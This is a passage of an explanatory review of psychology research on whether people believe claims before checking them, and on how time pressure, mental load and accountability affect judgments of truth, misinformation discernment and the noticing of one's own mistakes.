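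Two further experiments suggest that people check claims even when their task has nothing to do with truth. Students judged whether individual words in short sentences were spelled correctly. False sentences interfered with "yes" answers, and true sentences interfered with "no" answers. Richter and colleagues call this an epistemic Stroop effect, after the task in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour.

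Even a claim about something unfamiliar can be more or less plausible. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication of the Hopi study, adding statements that varied in plausibility. Gilbert's pattern did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, had already reported such a reversal with claims about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than true statements for false when the statements were plausible, and did the reverse when they were implausible. This is hard to explain with the Spinozan model, in which people believe a claim before assessing its plausibility.

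### Believing or guessing?

An interrupted person who calls a false statement true may believe it, or may not know and be guessing. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) argue that the person is guessing. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is the better guess for someone who has to choose without knowing. They call this the *informed Cartesian account*, because people begin undecided but use what they know about the situation when they have to guess.

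To test it, they adapted Gilbert's experiment with the smiles. Students watched 20 silent eight-second clips of people lying or telling the truth, and after each clip they learned which it was. On eight trials, a tone interrupted them. They later saw a photograph of each speaker and tried to remember whether that person had lied. One group of 42 students had to answer "lie" or "truth", while another group of 39 could also answer "unsure".

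Students who could not answer "unsure" chose "truth" 47% of the time without an interruption and 56% of the time with one. Among students who could, "truth" made up 48% and 51% of the remaining answers once the "unsure" ones were excluded, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Interruptions therefore biased answers towards "truth" mainly when students had to choose. The second group was small and also shifted slightly towards "truth", but the effect of interruption differed reliably between the groups.

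One objection is that someone who says "unsure" might still believe the claim unconsciously. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's evidence also consists of people's explicit answers, so this objection would undermine the case for the Spinozan model too. They also point out that the direction of the bias depends on the situation. For example, police officers tend to judge that suspects are lying, and people who expect to hear mostly lies lean towards "lie" from early on. If people first believed everything they understood, their expectations should not change that first reaction.

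Another way to deal with guessing is to estimate it. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) used a statistical model to separate whether people remember a claim, whether they remember its label, and how they guess when they remember neither or only the claim. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, such as that a jam contained no additives. Badges marked 48 of the claims as true or false, and the other 12 had no badge.

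If people tag only false claims, they should be unable to tell a claim with a "true" badge from an unchecked one, so they should remember "false" badges better. In Nadarevic and Bell's study, people remembered both kinds about equally well, whether most of the badges said "true" or most said "false". This also counts against the idea that people tag only surprising claims. The result favours the Cartesian model's account of memory, but Nadarevic and Bell did not distract anyone, so it does not show what effect interruptions have.

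Two earlier experiments used the same kind of statistical model but added a distraction. Students had to respond to pictures that appeared while they were reading whether a statement was true or false. In the first experiment, 65 students studied trivia statements, and the distraction weakened their memory for both "true" and "false" labels.

In the second experiment, 86 students studied Hopi statements, and their raw scores resembled Gilbert's. Distracted students gave fewer correct "false" answers but just as many correct "true" ones. After the model separated memory from guessing, the estimates showed that distraction had weakened only memory for "true" labels. Distracted students had also guessed "true" more often, which made up for what they had forgotten. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people remember and guess, and neither the Spinozan nor the Cartesian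 model predicts harm to "true" labels alone. Still, the experiment shows that the pattern in Gilbert's raw scores can arise even when distraction does not selectively harm memory for falsehood.

### Truth bias without distraction

In Gilbert's crime experiment, even readers who had no extra task recommended an extra year in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse. This may reflect *truth bias*, the tendency to believe information whether or not it is true. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) notes that many of Gilbert's analyses did not test whether undistracted people had this bias, and reports four experiments that did.

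In the first, 74 students in Brussels listened to crime reports that two speakers read aloud in turn. The students knew which speaker gave only true information and which gave only false. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have"). Both groups judged a criminal more severely when the false statements made the crime seem worse. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations among students who were counting and 0.57 among those who were not. Both groups also mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. Counting weakened the students' memory in general but did not make the false statements more influential.

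The second experiment, with 43 students, was much closer to Gilbert's. The students read the reports on a screen while half of them also searched for the digit 5. Again, the false statements influenced both groups, and distraction did not reliably increase the effect. This is weaker evidence against Gilbert than it seems, because the distracted students responded correctly on only about 18% of the digit trials and may have given most of their attention to the text. But they remembered fewer statements correctly than the other students, so the distraction did have some effect.

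In the original reports, most statements were true, so people might have learned to answer "true" when in doubt. The third experiment therefore used equal numbers of true and false statements and distracted nobody, but the bias remained. In the fourth, another 43 students read short summaries and then saw the remaining statements one at a time with their labels. Overall, they did not tend to misremember false statements as true, although some traces of the bias remained. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that people may store a label more easily with a separate statement than with part of a story, or that statements seem truer when they fit into a coherent story.

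They think the bias mainly arises after people have understood a statement. People may remember what a statement said but forget that it was false, and it may later seem true because it is familiar, an effect the next section covers. In the first experiment, students more often mistook statements they had never heard for false ones than for true ones, which would be expected if they took unfamiliarity as a sign of falsity. The experiments did not test this mechanism directly. If it is right, someone can reject a claim on reading it and come to believe it later, whereas in the Spinozan model belief comes first.

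### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue that people have *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental mechanisms for screening what others tell them, and so are not gullible by default. They reason that communication can last only if listeners have some protection against false and harmful messages. Speakers could easily exploit listeners who believed whatever they heard, and those listeners would do better to stop listening. On this view, people often automatically compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest.

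This leads to a different prediction about mental load. Mercier argues that people who cannot think a message through generally fall back on their prior beliefs, so load makes them stubborn more than gullible. Suppose a woman thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and a colleague tells her it costs 5. She has to follow the arithmetic to see that he is right. If she is too busy to do that, she won't simply adopt his answer, because it conflicts with her own.

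Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Richter and colleagues cite persuasion research by Duane Wegener and others in which people kept their beliefs despite persuasive messages, even when they were under mental load and had little personal interest in the topic. Wegener and colleagues suggested that people can use their own attitude as a quick signal to accept or reject a message. The experiments with implausible statements and firm beliefs also suggest that prior knowledge protects people without much effort.

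Distrust can act quickly too. In another experiment that Richter and colleagues describe, people learned to associate certain faces with false messages. Later they saw one of these faces, then a word, and a tenth of a second later another word, which they had to classify as an adjective or a noun. After a distrusted face, the first word helped people classify the other more when the two were opposites, such as "hollow" and "full", than when they were synonyms. People hardly had time for deliberate doubt, so distrust seems to have brought the opposite to mind automatically.

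However, prior beliefs protect people only when they have relevant ones. The students in Brussels knew nothing about the two criminals except what they heard, and false statements influenced them even though they knew which speaker to disbelieve. Prior beliefs can also make people reject true claims, so resisting influence is not always good judgment. The woman who sticks to 10 cents resists her colleague's influence but rejects the correct answer, and she would resist the truth in the same way on any other subject where her prior belief was wrong.

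Gilbert's result has held up better than his explanation. Several later experiments also found that interrupting people leads them to call more false statements true, at least when the statements are uninformative or unrelated to what they know and they have to answer true or false. But his claim that understanding a sentence always means believing it does not fit the results of experiments that used implausible statements, tested statements people had firm beliefs about, or let people answer "unsure". Some information does seem to influence people before they have checked it properly, and this can affect their decisions, as it did with the prison sentences.

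The Cartesian model is right that people can understand a claim and remain undecided, but it may separate understanding from checking too sharply. Richter and colleagues argue that people must draw on what they know to picture the situation a sentence describes, so they usually begin checking a claim as they understand it. The vigilance view explains this early checking well, but the checking offers less protection against plausible claims like the one in the cousin's message. Cities do sometimes shut off the water, and the man has no reason to think his cousin would lie to him. If he quickly compared the message with what he knows, he would find little reason to doubt it. He would have to think a little longer to wonder why the city hadn't told him itself.

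## What do time pressure and mental load do to judgments of truth?

If the man with his cousin's message is in a hurry or has something else on his mind, he may never wonder why the city hasn't told him directly. Logic problems are useful for studying this kind of failure because researchers know which answer is correct and which wrong answer is tempting.

People often accept a faulty argument because they already believe its conclusion, a mistake called *belief bias*. One such argument is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since cats also need water and aren't flowers. In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave some people 10 seconds to judge whether a conclusion followed, and gave others unlimited time. The hurried people made more mistakes and showed more belief bias.

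De Neys reported in 2006 that on several classic problems, people took much longer to give correct answers than tempting wrong ones. Another of his papers from that year helped to establish that memorizing dot patterns burdens the mental resources people reason with. These findings suggest that correct answers take time, but they don't show that people begin with the tempting answer and then correct it. As Bago and De Neys point out, someone might reason carefully from the start and never consider the tempting answer.

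They tested this in four experiments with 419 people. Each person answered eight syllogisms and eight base-rate problems like the one about Dan, first quickly and then again with no time limit. In half the problems, the tempting answer was wrong. One experiment only asked for a quick first answer, and the others added a three-second deadline, a dot pattern to remember, or both. The deadline was tight, since people in a separate test needed almost three seconds just to read the last part of a problem and click. The table gives the results for problems where the tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

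| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had usually been right too (75% of the time on the base-rate problems and 88% on the syllogisms). Deadlines and the dot task did not make these early right answers less common. Extra time raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points on the base-rate problems and two on the syllogisms, because people seldom changed their answers.

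Some of the early right answers must have been lucky guesses, since each problem had only two options. The problems where the tempting answer was correct can be used to estimate how many. People's first answers to these were wrong about 8% of the time on base-rate problems and 23% on syllogisms. If all those errors came from guessing, guesses would also have produced right first answers to about 8% and 23% of the misleading problems. The actual figures were 33% and 46%, so luck explains only part of the result. Bago and De Neys also describe an experiment in which people were asked only whether a conclusion was believable. They were still slower and made more mistakes when its believability conflicted with its logic.

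People therefore give fewer correct answers under a deadline, but they still get many right. The size of the drop should depend on whether they can reach the answer quickly, which may differ between news and syllogisms.

### Headlines under a deadline

Some psychologists argue that deliberation can make people worse at judging political news, because they use it mainly to defend their political identity. If so, people who think longer should believe more headlines that suit their party and fewer that don't, whether or not they are true. Others expect deliberation to help people tell true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines favour.

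Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested these predictions with 1,012 online workers. Each person judged 16 real headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. About 600 people answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then answered again with no deadline and no dots to remember. The rest answered once, taking as long as they liked.

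When people reconsidered their fast answers, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. They were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, but this preference was equally strong in their fast and slow answers. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, deliberation also made people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

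In signal detection terms, people who come to believe fewer falsehoods but just as many truths have become both more discerning and more sceptical. Suppose they accept 60% of true headlines both times, but 30% of false ones at first and 22% after thinking. Then d-prime, which measures discernment, rises from 0.78 to 1.03, and *c*, which measures scepticism of headlines in general, rises from 0.14 to 0.26. On these figures, hurry would make people less discerning and slightly more inclined to believe headlines in general.

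An unplanned comparison by Bago and colleagues complicates the finding about true headlines. They compared the fast answers with those of the people who had answered only once. The hurried people believed more false headlines, as expected, but also fewer true headlines that went against their party, so time pressure may also make people less likely to believe some unwelcome truths.

Answering quickly also seems to have influenced people's later judgments. On neutral headlines and those that went against their party, people who had first given a fast answer gave less accurate final answers than people who answered only once. They may have partly stuck to their first answers. If so, comparing people's fast and slow answers underestimates how much they gain from having time at the start.

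Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a deadline without adding mental load in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They showed 760 American Republicans and Democrats 16 true and 16 false headlines in the format of Facebook posts and paid them for each correct judgment. Half the participants had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the 6.9 seconds a pilot group typically took, and the others had no time limit.

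The deadline reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, or about three extra mistakes per 100 headlines. People made more mistakes on both true and false headlines. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d-prime, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, with a 95% credible interval for the drop of 0.18 to 0.34. Readers with and without the deadline both tended to answer "false", and the deadline did not reliably change that tendency.

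Sultan and colleagues also examined three other influences on people's judgments:

- **Analytic thinking:** People who scored higher on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true from false, and they kept this advantage under the deadline.
- **Political congruence:** People were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their party, but they were not reliably better or worse at discriminating among such headlines. The deadline changed neither result.
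- **Familiarity:** People were much more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, and they were worse at telling familiar true headlines from familiar false ones. Familiarity had by far the largest effect on response bias, though the deadline weakened it slightly.

One result partly supports the idea that people use reasoning to defend their side. Without a deadline, high scorers on the reflection test favoured their own party's headlines slightly more than low scorers did. But an earlier analysis of similar data had not found this effect.

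Mental load alone, by contrast, had little effect on judgments of truth in one study. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) asked 634 people, nearly all students at Chilean universities, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. Each person judged half the headlines while remembering a five-digit number and half with nothing to remember. They accepted 9.2% of false headlines with the number in mind and 8.4% without it, a difference too small to be reliable. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones and their general tendency to accept or reject headlines hardly changed either.

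This result is only weak evidence that load is harmless. Most people found the headlines easy, with d-prime around 2.8, so they may not have needed much deliberation. They also had no deadline and took about 0.7 seconds longer per headline while remembering a number, which may have made up for the distraction. Puebla and colleagues recommend testing load again with more ambiguous claims.

### Does hurry make repeated claims more convincing?

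Sultan and colleagues asked people whether they recognized each headline after they had judged it, so some people may have said they recognized a headline because they had just decided it was true. Experiments on the *illusory truth effect* avoid this problem by repeating some statements and not others. People judge repeated statements to be true more often than new ones, as Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977.

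One explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If remembering relevant facts takes longer than noticing ease, hurried people should rely more on ease, so repetition should affect them more. Another explanation is that a repeated statement activates more connected associations in memory, and people use these associations together with whatever else they know to judge whether it is true. In that case, the effect of repetition needn't grow when time is short.

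Three experiments published in 2021 tested this with 317 people at the University of Mannheim in Germany. In the first, people saw statements such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal" and later judged whether these and some new statements were true. One group had 650 milliseconds to respond once the answer options appeared. People called 61% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones, and the deadline did not reliably change this difference.

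The later experiments used recorded statements, including some easy ones that people were likely to know about. The last experiment also paraphrased the repeated statements, so that people couldn't just recognize the opening words, and gave each person a deadline based on how fast they usually answered. Repetition again made statements seem truer, and time pressure did not strengthen the effect. The combined data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it made the illusory truth effect larger. But Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2016) found a slightly smaller effect when people had both the motivation and the mental capacity to think carefully, so mental load and low motivation may strengthen the effect a little.

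Time pressure made people worse at telling true from false when they judged headlines, but not when they judged easy statements. This may be partly because the deadline for easy statements began only when the recording ended, so people could start thinking while they listened. The recordings in one experiment lasted about four seconds on average. People given headlines had only a few seconds to both read and judge them. They also often had to work out whether an unfamiliar event was plausible, which probably takes longer than remembering a simple fact.

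### Settling for less evidence

Models of *evidence accumulation* offer a simple explanation for why hurry can reduce discrimination without making people more gullible. Imagine that a reader notices one clue at a time about a headline, such as an odd phrase or a plausible detail. Each clue favours "true" or "false", and she answers when one side is ahead by a set number of clues. That number is her *decision threshold*. If each clue independently points the right way with probability *p*, and her threshold is *k*, her chance of answering correctly is

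1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

Suppose each clue is right 55% of the time. If she waits until one answer leads by five clues, she answers correctly 73% of the time and needs about 23 clues on average. If a deadline makes her settle for a lead of four, she answers correctly 69% of the time and needs about 15 clues. The deadline cuts the clues she needs by roughly a third and adds about four mistakes per 100 headlines. The clues are invented, and the numbers were chosen to come close to Sultan and colleagues' results.

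The clues are noisy, so even a true headline may produce a run of clues that favour "false". Later clues usually outweigh such a run if the reader's threshold is high, but a reader with a low threshold may answer before they arrive. A lower threshold therefore leads to more mistakes on both true and false headlines, without making the reader lean further towards either answer.

A general lean can arise in this model in more than one way. A reader who expects many fake headlines might start with a lead of one clue for "false". That lead would matter slightly more under a deadline, because she would need fewer further clues to reach her threshold. She might instead count a headline's familiarity as evidence that it is true. Familiarity would then matter slightly less under a deadline, because she would collect less evidence of any kind. Sultan and colleagues found a small drop in the effect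 of familiarity, which fits this second possibility. They suggest using such models to study headline judgments but did not fit one to their data.

Mental load, unlike time pressure, may leave a reader's threshold unchanged. Remembering a number may instead make her notice clues more slowly or misjudge more of them. If she has no deadline, she can keep going until she has enough evidence, which would explain why the Chilean students took longer but were about as accurate. A reader who is also short of time can't do that. Bago and colleagues imposed both constraints at once, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. A lower threshold alone also doesn't explain why people in that study reconsidered false headlines more than true ones.

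### Poor discernment, gullibility or partisan bias?

Hurry accounts for only a small part of people's mistakes about headlines. In Sultan and colleagues' study, people with no deadline still got about 27% of their answers wrong. Such errors can come from any of the three factors in the 2026 review by Gawronski and colleagues: poor discernment, general gullibility and myside bias. (Their "threshold" is the cut-off *c*, not the amount of evidence a person collects before answering.)

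People are often better at telling true from false than public debate about misinformation suggests. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, Gawronski estimates that people classify about 75% of claims correctly. But accuracy depends heavily on the claims. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines, and the results imply accuracy of about 59%. They also asked 222 people in Britain and the United States to judge claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and those results imply accuracy of about 71%.

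In both studies, people rejected true claims more often than they accepted false ones, so general gullibility was not the main problem. They rejected 54% of the true political headlines and accepted 28% of the false ones. For the vaccine claims, the figures were 34% and 24%. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, challenges the assumption that gullibility is the main cause of inaccurate beliefs. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the project, they argue that bias more often leads people to reject truths than to accept falsehoods.

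People may be unusually suspicious in experiments where half of the claims are false. Most news outside the laboratory is true, so they may be less likely to judge claims false there. If they are just as suspicious in everyday life, they will reject many more truths than falsehoods because they come across more truths.

Gullibility still helps explain which people believe the most falsehoods. In the political study, Hubeny and colleagues used people's answers to half of the headlines to predict how many false headlines they would accept in the other half. All three factors helped, but a general readiness to accept claims was usually the strongest predictor, even though the average reader was sceptical.

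Myside bias was also large. On average, people's cut-off for accepting a headline was 0.66 standard deviations lower when the headline suited their party than when it didn't. Combined with the averages for discernment and overall threshold, this implies that a typical reader would accept about 58% of true headlines and 38% of false ones when they suited her party, but only about 33% and 17% when they favoured the other party. She would therefore be slightly more likely to believe a false headline that suited her party than a true one that favoured the other.

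*Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke) also reports a strong partisan bias, in four experiments with 2,423 people. This bias predicted belief in misinformation more strongly and reliably than a poor ability to tell true from false information did. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) reports that myside bias and partisanship explained susceptibility better than analytic thinking did. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) reports a similarly strong belief bias outside party politics, in three experiments with 961 people in the United States and Britain.

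Partisan bias and poor discernment also seem to depend on different things. In Gawronski, Ng and Luke's experiments, people were better at telling true claims from false ones when they reflected more while reading them, and showed stronger partisan bias when they felt more confident. This fits the headline studies, in which time to think improved discernment but barely changed people's preference for their own party's news. More time might help a reader spot an implausible detail, but she could still dismiss a true report because it favours the other side.

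## Do people in a hurry still notice their own mistakes?

The deadline in Sultan and colleagues' experiment caused readers to make about three extra mistakes per 100 headlines. A reader who senses which of her answers might be wrong can limit the harm by checking them later or keeping them to herself. If hurrying also weakens that sense, she will pass on her mistakes as confidently as her correct answers. Accuracy scores measure the extra mistakes, but not whether readers can tell which of their answers are doubtful.

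*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their errors. It differs from caution, because someone can doubt all her answers equally without knowing which are wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 headlines, half of them true. Both get 70 right, making 15 mistakes on true headlines and 15 on false ones, and both feel sure of 50 answers.

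| Reader | Sure and right | Sure but wrong | Unsure but right | Unsure and wrong | d-prime | Meta-d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 37 | 13 | 33 | 17 | 1.05 | 0.40 |

If they rechecked only the answers they were unsure of, Anna would find 20 of her 30 mistakes and Ben 17. Someone whose confidence had nothing to do with accuracy would find 15.

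In signal detection theory, people should feel sure when a headline seems much more or much less plausible than their cut-off. If their confidence is based on all the information behind their answers, their d-prime therefore predicts how many wrong answers they should feel sure of. To find *meta-d-prime*, researchers work backwards from the confidence ratings to the d-prime that would produce them. Anna's meta-d-prime is close to her d-prime. Ben's confidence ratings are those expected from a reader who got only 58 headlines right.

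People find it harder to spot their own mistakes when a task is harder, so anything that lowers d-prime tends to lower meta-d-prime too. To allow for this, researchers divide meta-d-prime by d-prime and call the result the *M-ratio*. It is 0.95 for Anna and 0.38 for Ben.

### Two tasks at once

Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, asked students to put one or four letters into alphabetical order in their heads. Two patches of visual noise then appeared for 33 milliseconds. The students chose the patch that contained a faint striped pattern, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and answered a question about the letters, such as whether T came third. The analysis covered 51 students in two experiments.

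With four letters to remember, students were worse at finding the stripes. Meta-d-prime fell roughly in proportion, so the M-ratio did not reliably change overall, but it did depend on how much rearranging the letters needed. When the four letters were already nearly in order, the M-ratio averaged 0.71 in both experiments, about the same as with one letter (0.74 and 0.68). When they needed a lot of rearranging, it averaged only 0.54 and 0.46. Students were no worse at finding the stripes than with the nearly ordered letters, but they were less sure of their right answers and surer of their wrong ones.

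For someone as accurate as Anna, a fall in the M-ratio from 0.7 to 0.5 would mean about one more mistake among her 50 confident answers. The estimates are also noisy, because each student completed at most about 100 trials with each kind of four-letter string. If the result is right, reasoning experiments usually use the milder kind of load, since participants hold a dot pattern or a number in mind without rearranging it.

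Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, found no such harm. They imagined a pilot who makes a mistake while watching gauges, talking to air traffic control and steadying the plane in a storm, and asked whether multitasking would also keep the pilot from noticing the mistake. In four experiments, 87 people watched a cloud of dots and judged whether the white ones were moving up or down, whether there were more red or blue ones, or both, and rated their confidence in each answer.

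Doing both tasks slowed people down and made them worse at judging colour. Yet their M-ratio did not fall in either task, and for colour it rose from about 0.69 to 0.86. Konishi and colleagues tested several explanations for the rise, including slower answers and greater motivation, but none accounted for it. They note that asking people to rate their confidence after every answer may have kept them alert to their mistakes.

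*Can you accurately monitor your behaviors while multitasking?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, harder experiment by Konishi's group. People tracked a moving target, made visual judgments and kept recent sounds in memory, either separately or all at once. They judged their own performance least accurately when they did all three together.

In Guo and colleagues' first experiment, 115 people studied 36 word pairs and estimated how likely they were to remember each one. Some also had to identify one or two tones per pair while studying. People who heard no tones expected to remember about 48% of the pairs but remembered 30%. Those who heard two tones per pair expected to remember 47% but remembered only 17%. They were also worse at predicting which pairs they would remember.

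In a second experiment, 77 students studied word pairs, and about half also responded to notification sounds from messaging apps. The students who responded to the sounds were again more overconfident, but they were not reliably worse at telling which pairs they would remember. Neither measure corrects for performance on the main task as the M-ratio does, so poorer memory may explain part of the result.

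Two other studies found little or no harm from extra demands. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement in a Cultural Evolution Task* (2022) reports that M-ratios were fairly low overall and no lower under memory load. In the first experiment in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka, 2026), 66 people named the font colour of colour words. On half the trials, a line also appeared, and they had to report whether it was above or below the word. The extra task lowered meta-d-prime but not the M-ratio.

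The results may conflict partly because some of the extra tasks were more demanding than others. People's self-monitoring seems to hold up when they keep a few items in mind or judge two features of the same picture, but it suffers when they have to rearrange letters or do three unrelated tasks. This explanation came after the results, and nobody has established in advance how much demand is too much.

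### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People who answer too soon may get the information they were missing a moment later. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had people judge whether dots were moving left or right and answer by moving their hand to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so people could see nothing new, but they sometimes started towards one target and then swerved to the other.

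The explanation is that the brain needs time to process what the eyes see, so it is still processing some evidence when a person commits to an answer. In Resulaj and colleagues' model, which is also based on evidence accumulation, this late evidence then confirms or reverses the choice.

Pausing after answering can help a reader who had no time to pause before. The hurried reader in the previous section, who answers once one side leads by four clues, gets 69% of headlines right. Suppose 15 more clues occur to her just after she answers, each again right 55% of the time, and she switches if most of her clues now favour the other side. Over 100 headlines, she will correct about eight of her 31 mistakes and change about five of her 69 right answers to wrong ones, which raises her accuracy to 72%. Even when she doesn't switch, the later clues tend to lower her confidence in wrong answers and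 raise it in right ones.

In three studies, Yu, Pleskac and Zeigenfuse found that people's confidence in a choice can arise at least partly from what they process after making it (*Dynamics of postdecisional processing of confidence*, 2015). Most earlier theories had assumed that choice and confidence form at the same time, from the same information. Researchers still disagree about how this later processing works. Grogan, Rys and Kelly contrast models in which the original weighing of evidence continues with models in which a separate process evaluates the choice (*Confidence is predicted by pre- and post-choice decision signal dynamics*, 2023).

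More time doesn't always help. Navajas, Bahrami and Latham point out that, with time, confidence should become a better guide to whether a choice was right if people weigh later evidence impartially, and a worse one if they favour evidence that supports their choice. This bias might explain why, on some headlines, people who first gave a fast answer ended up less accurate than people who had time from the start. National Geographic's *Why people change their minds at the last second* cautions that Resulaj and colleagues' model covers split-second reversals, and that slower changes of mind, which may involve memory or new facts, could work differently.

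In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) tested whether people who hurry can still spot their errors. They told 32 people to judge the direction of moving dots as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurately as possible in others. Hurrying cut response times from 832 to 650 milliseconds and accuracy from 78.8% to 76.2%. But people's M-ratio, which measures how well their confidence separates correct answers from errors given how well they do the task, was higher when they hurried (0.74 compared with 0.51). People who answer too soon make many mistakes that they can spot from evidence they process just afterward. When they take their time, more of their mistakes come from poor evidence, which makes them harder to spot.

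Desender and colleagues argue that the M-ratio is a flawed measure because it can rise when people become less cautious, so they don't conclude that haste improves self-knowledge. They therefore also estimated how strongly evidence kept building up after a choice, relative to before it, and found no reliable difference between fast and careful blocks. At least in this simple task, people made more errors when they hurried but showed no sign of becoming worse at noticing them.

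A slower task produced a similar result. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) reports that people solving visual puzzles were 0.59 standard deviations less accurate and 0.69 standard deviations less confident with a 10-minute limit than with unlimited time. They seem to have known they were doing worse, though lower average confidence doesn't show that they knew which answers were wrong.

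### Sensing conflict under pressure

Unlike moving dots, the bat-and-ball problem brings a tempting wrong answer to mind. Researchers test whether people sense that such an answer may be wrong by comparing problems where the tempting answer is wrong, such as the one about Dan, with versions where it is right.

Bago and De Neys cite several studies in which even people who gave the tempting wrong answer showed signs of conflict. Compared with a matching problem without conflict, they took longer, felt less sure afterwards, and had more activity in brain regions associated with detecting conflict. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong but given the wrong answer anyway. Bago and De Neys acknowledge that other researchers dispute some of this indirect evidence.

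Experiments, some with a three-second deadline and a dot pattern to remember, suggest that conflict between the right answer and a tempting wrong one can arise quickly. People who got the right answer at once were highly confident in it, even though the tempting answer was competing with it. This fits De Neys's view that intuition can supply both answers. The results are less informative about hurried people who get the answer wrong, and those people most need a warning.

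One objection is that monitoring takes attention, so busy people may have too little left for it. Guo and colleagues argue that doing a task and monitoring it draw on the same limited resources. *Metacognition is mentally demanding*, a conference abstract, proposes that people use shortcuts to avoid the effort of monitoring. It also points out that researchers usually run hundreds of trials without rewarding people for judging their own performance well, so researchers may have overlooked how much effort these judgments take. However, *Conscious access in the near absence of attention* (2018) reports that people attending to something else could still judge their own perception of complex images, but not simple ones.

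Guzda and colleagues' second experiment may reconcile these findings. They measured muscle activity in 47 people to detect *partial errors*, in which the wrong hand starts to respond before the correct one takes over. People were more confident that they had made a partial error when the muscle activity in the wrong hand was stronger and when the correction took longer. Both links were weaker when they also had to report the line. Busy people may therefore still produce signals of a mistake but make less use of them.

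### Does noticing or acting fail first?

Under time pressure, people probably stop acting on their doubts before they stop noticing problems. A strict deadline can prevent a person from revising an answer she already suspects is wrong. Even with unlimited time to reconsider, people in Bago and De Neys's experiments kept most of their wrong first answers. Some of them may have sensed nothing wrong, but the studies of conflict suggest that others sensed a problem and still didn't change their answer.

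Unlike time pressure, heavy mental load can also make people less likely to notice their mistakes. In a driving simulation that Guo and colleagues describe, people talking on a hands-free phone made more serious errors than other drivers but did not recall making more. Giving people a chance to correct their mistakes may achieve little if they don't realize they are making them.

There is fairly good evidence that people in a hurry still notice their mistakes in split-second visual choices, but much weaker evidence that they do when judging news or arguments. It is even less certain whether people stop noticing mistakes or stop correcting them first, because the dual-task experiments measured only noticing. Participants rated their answers but could not change them. A direct test would measure people's confidence under pressure and then let them choose which answers to revise.

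If the man with his cousin's message is only in a hurry, he may have second thoughts moments after forwarding it, in time to tell his family that he isn't sure, but he may never have them if he forwards it while following a complicated phone call.

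## Does having to answer to others make people think more carefully?

If the man with his cousin's message pictures his sister asking where he got it, he has to look at it as she would. He may then notice that he has only his cousin's word for it, and look for an announcement from the city before she can ask. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this *preemptive self-criticism*. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe how people preparing for the objections a well-informed audience might raise analyse the evidence more carefully than they otherwise would and pay particular attention to anything that doesn't fit.

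In 1983, Tetlock tested whether having to justify a judgment weakens the influence of first impressions. People read the evidence from a murder trial, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to explain their judgment gave extra weight to what they read first, which psychologists call a *primacy effect*. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment showed no primacy effect and remembered more of the evidence. Those who learned this only after reading still gave extra weight to the early evidence.

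The difference in timing suggests that accountability changed how people took in the evidence. The late group had already read the later evidence in light of their first impression when they heard that they would have to explain themselves. People who can reread the evidence may gain more from a late warning.

Tetlock and Boettger mention two other benefits of accountability from this research. When people predicted how others had answered a personality test, accountability made their predictions more accurate and their confidence more realistic. It also reduced the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character or opinions and overlook their situation. For example, readers tend to think the writer of an essay believes what it says, even when they know someone else chose the position.

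### Which audiences help

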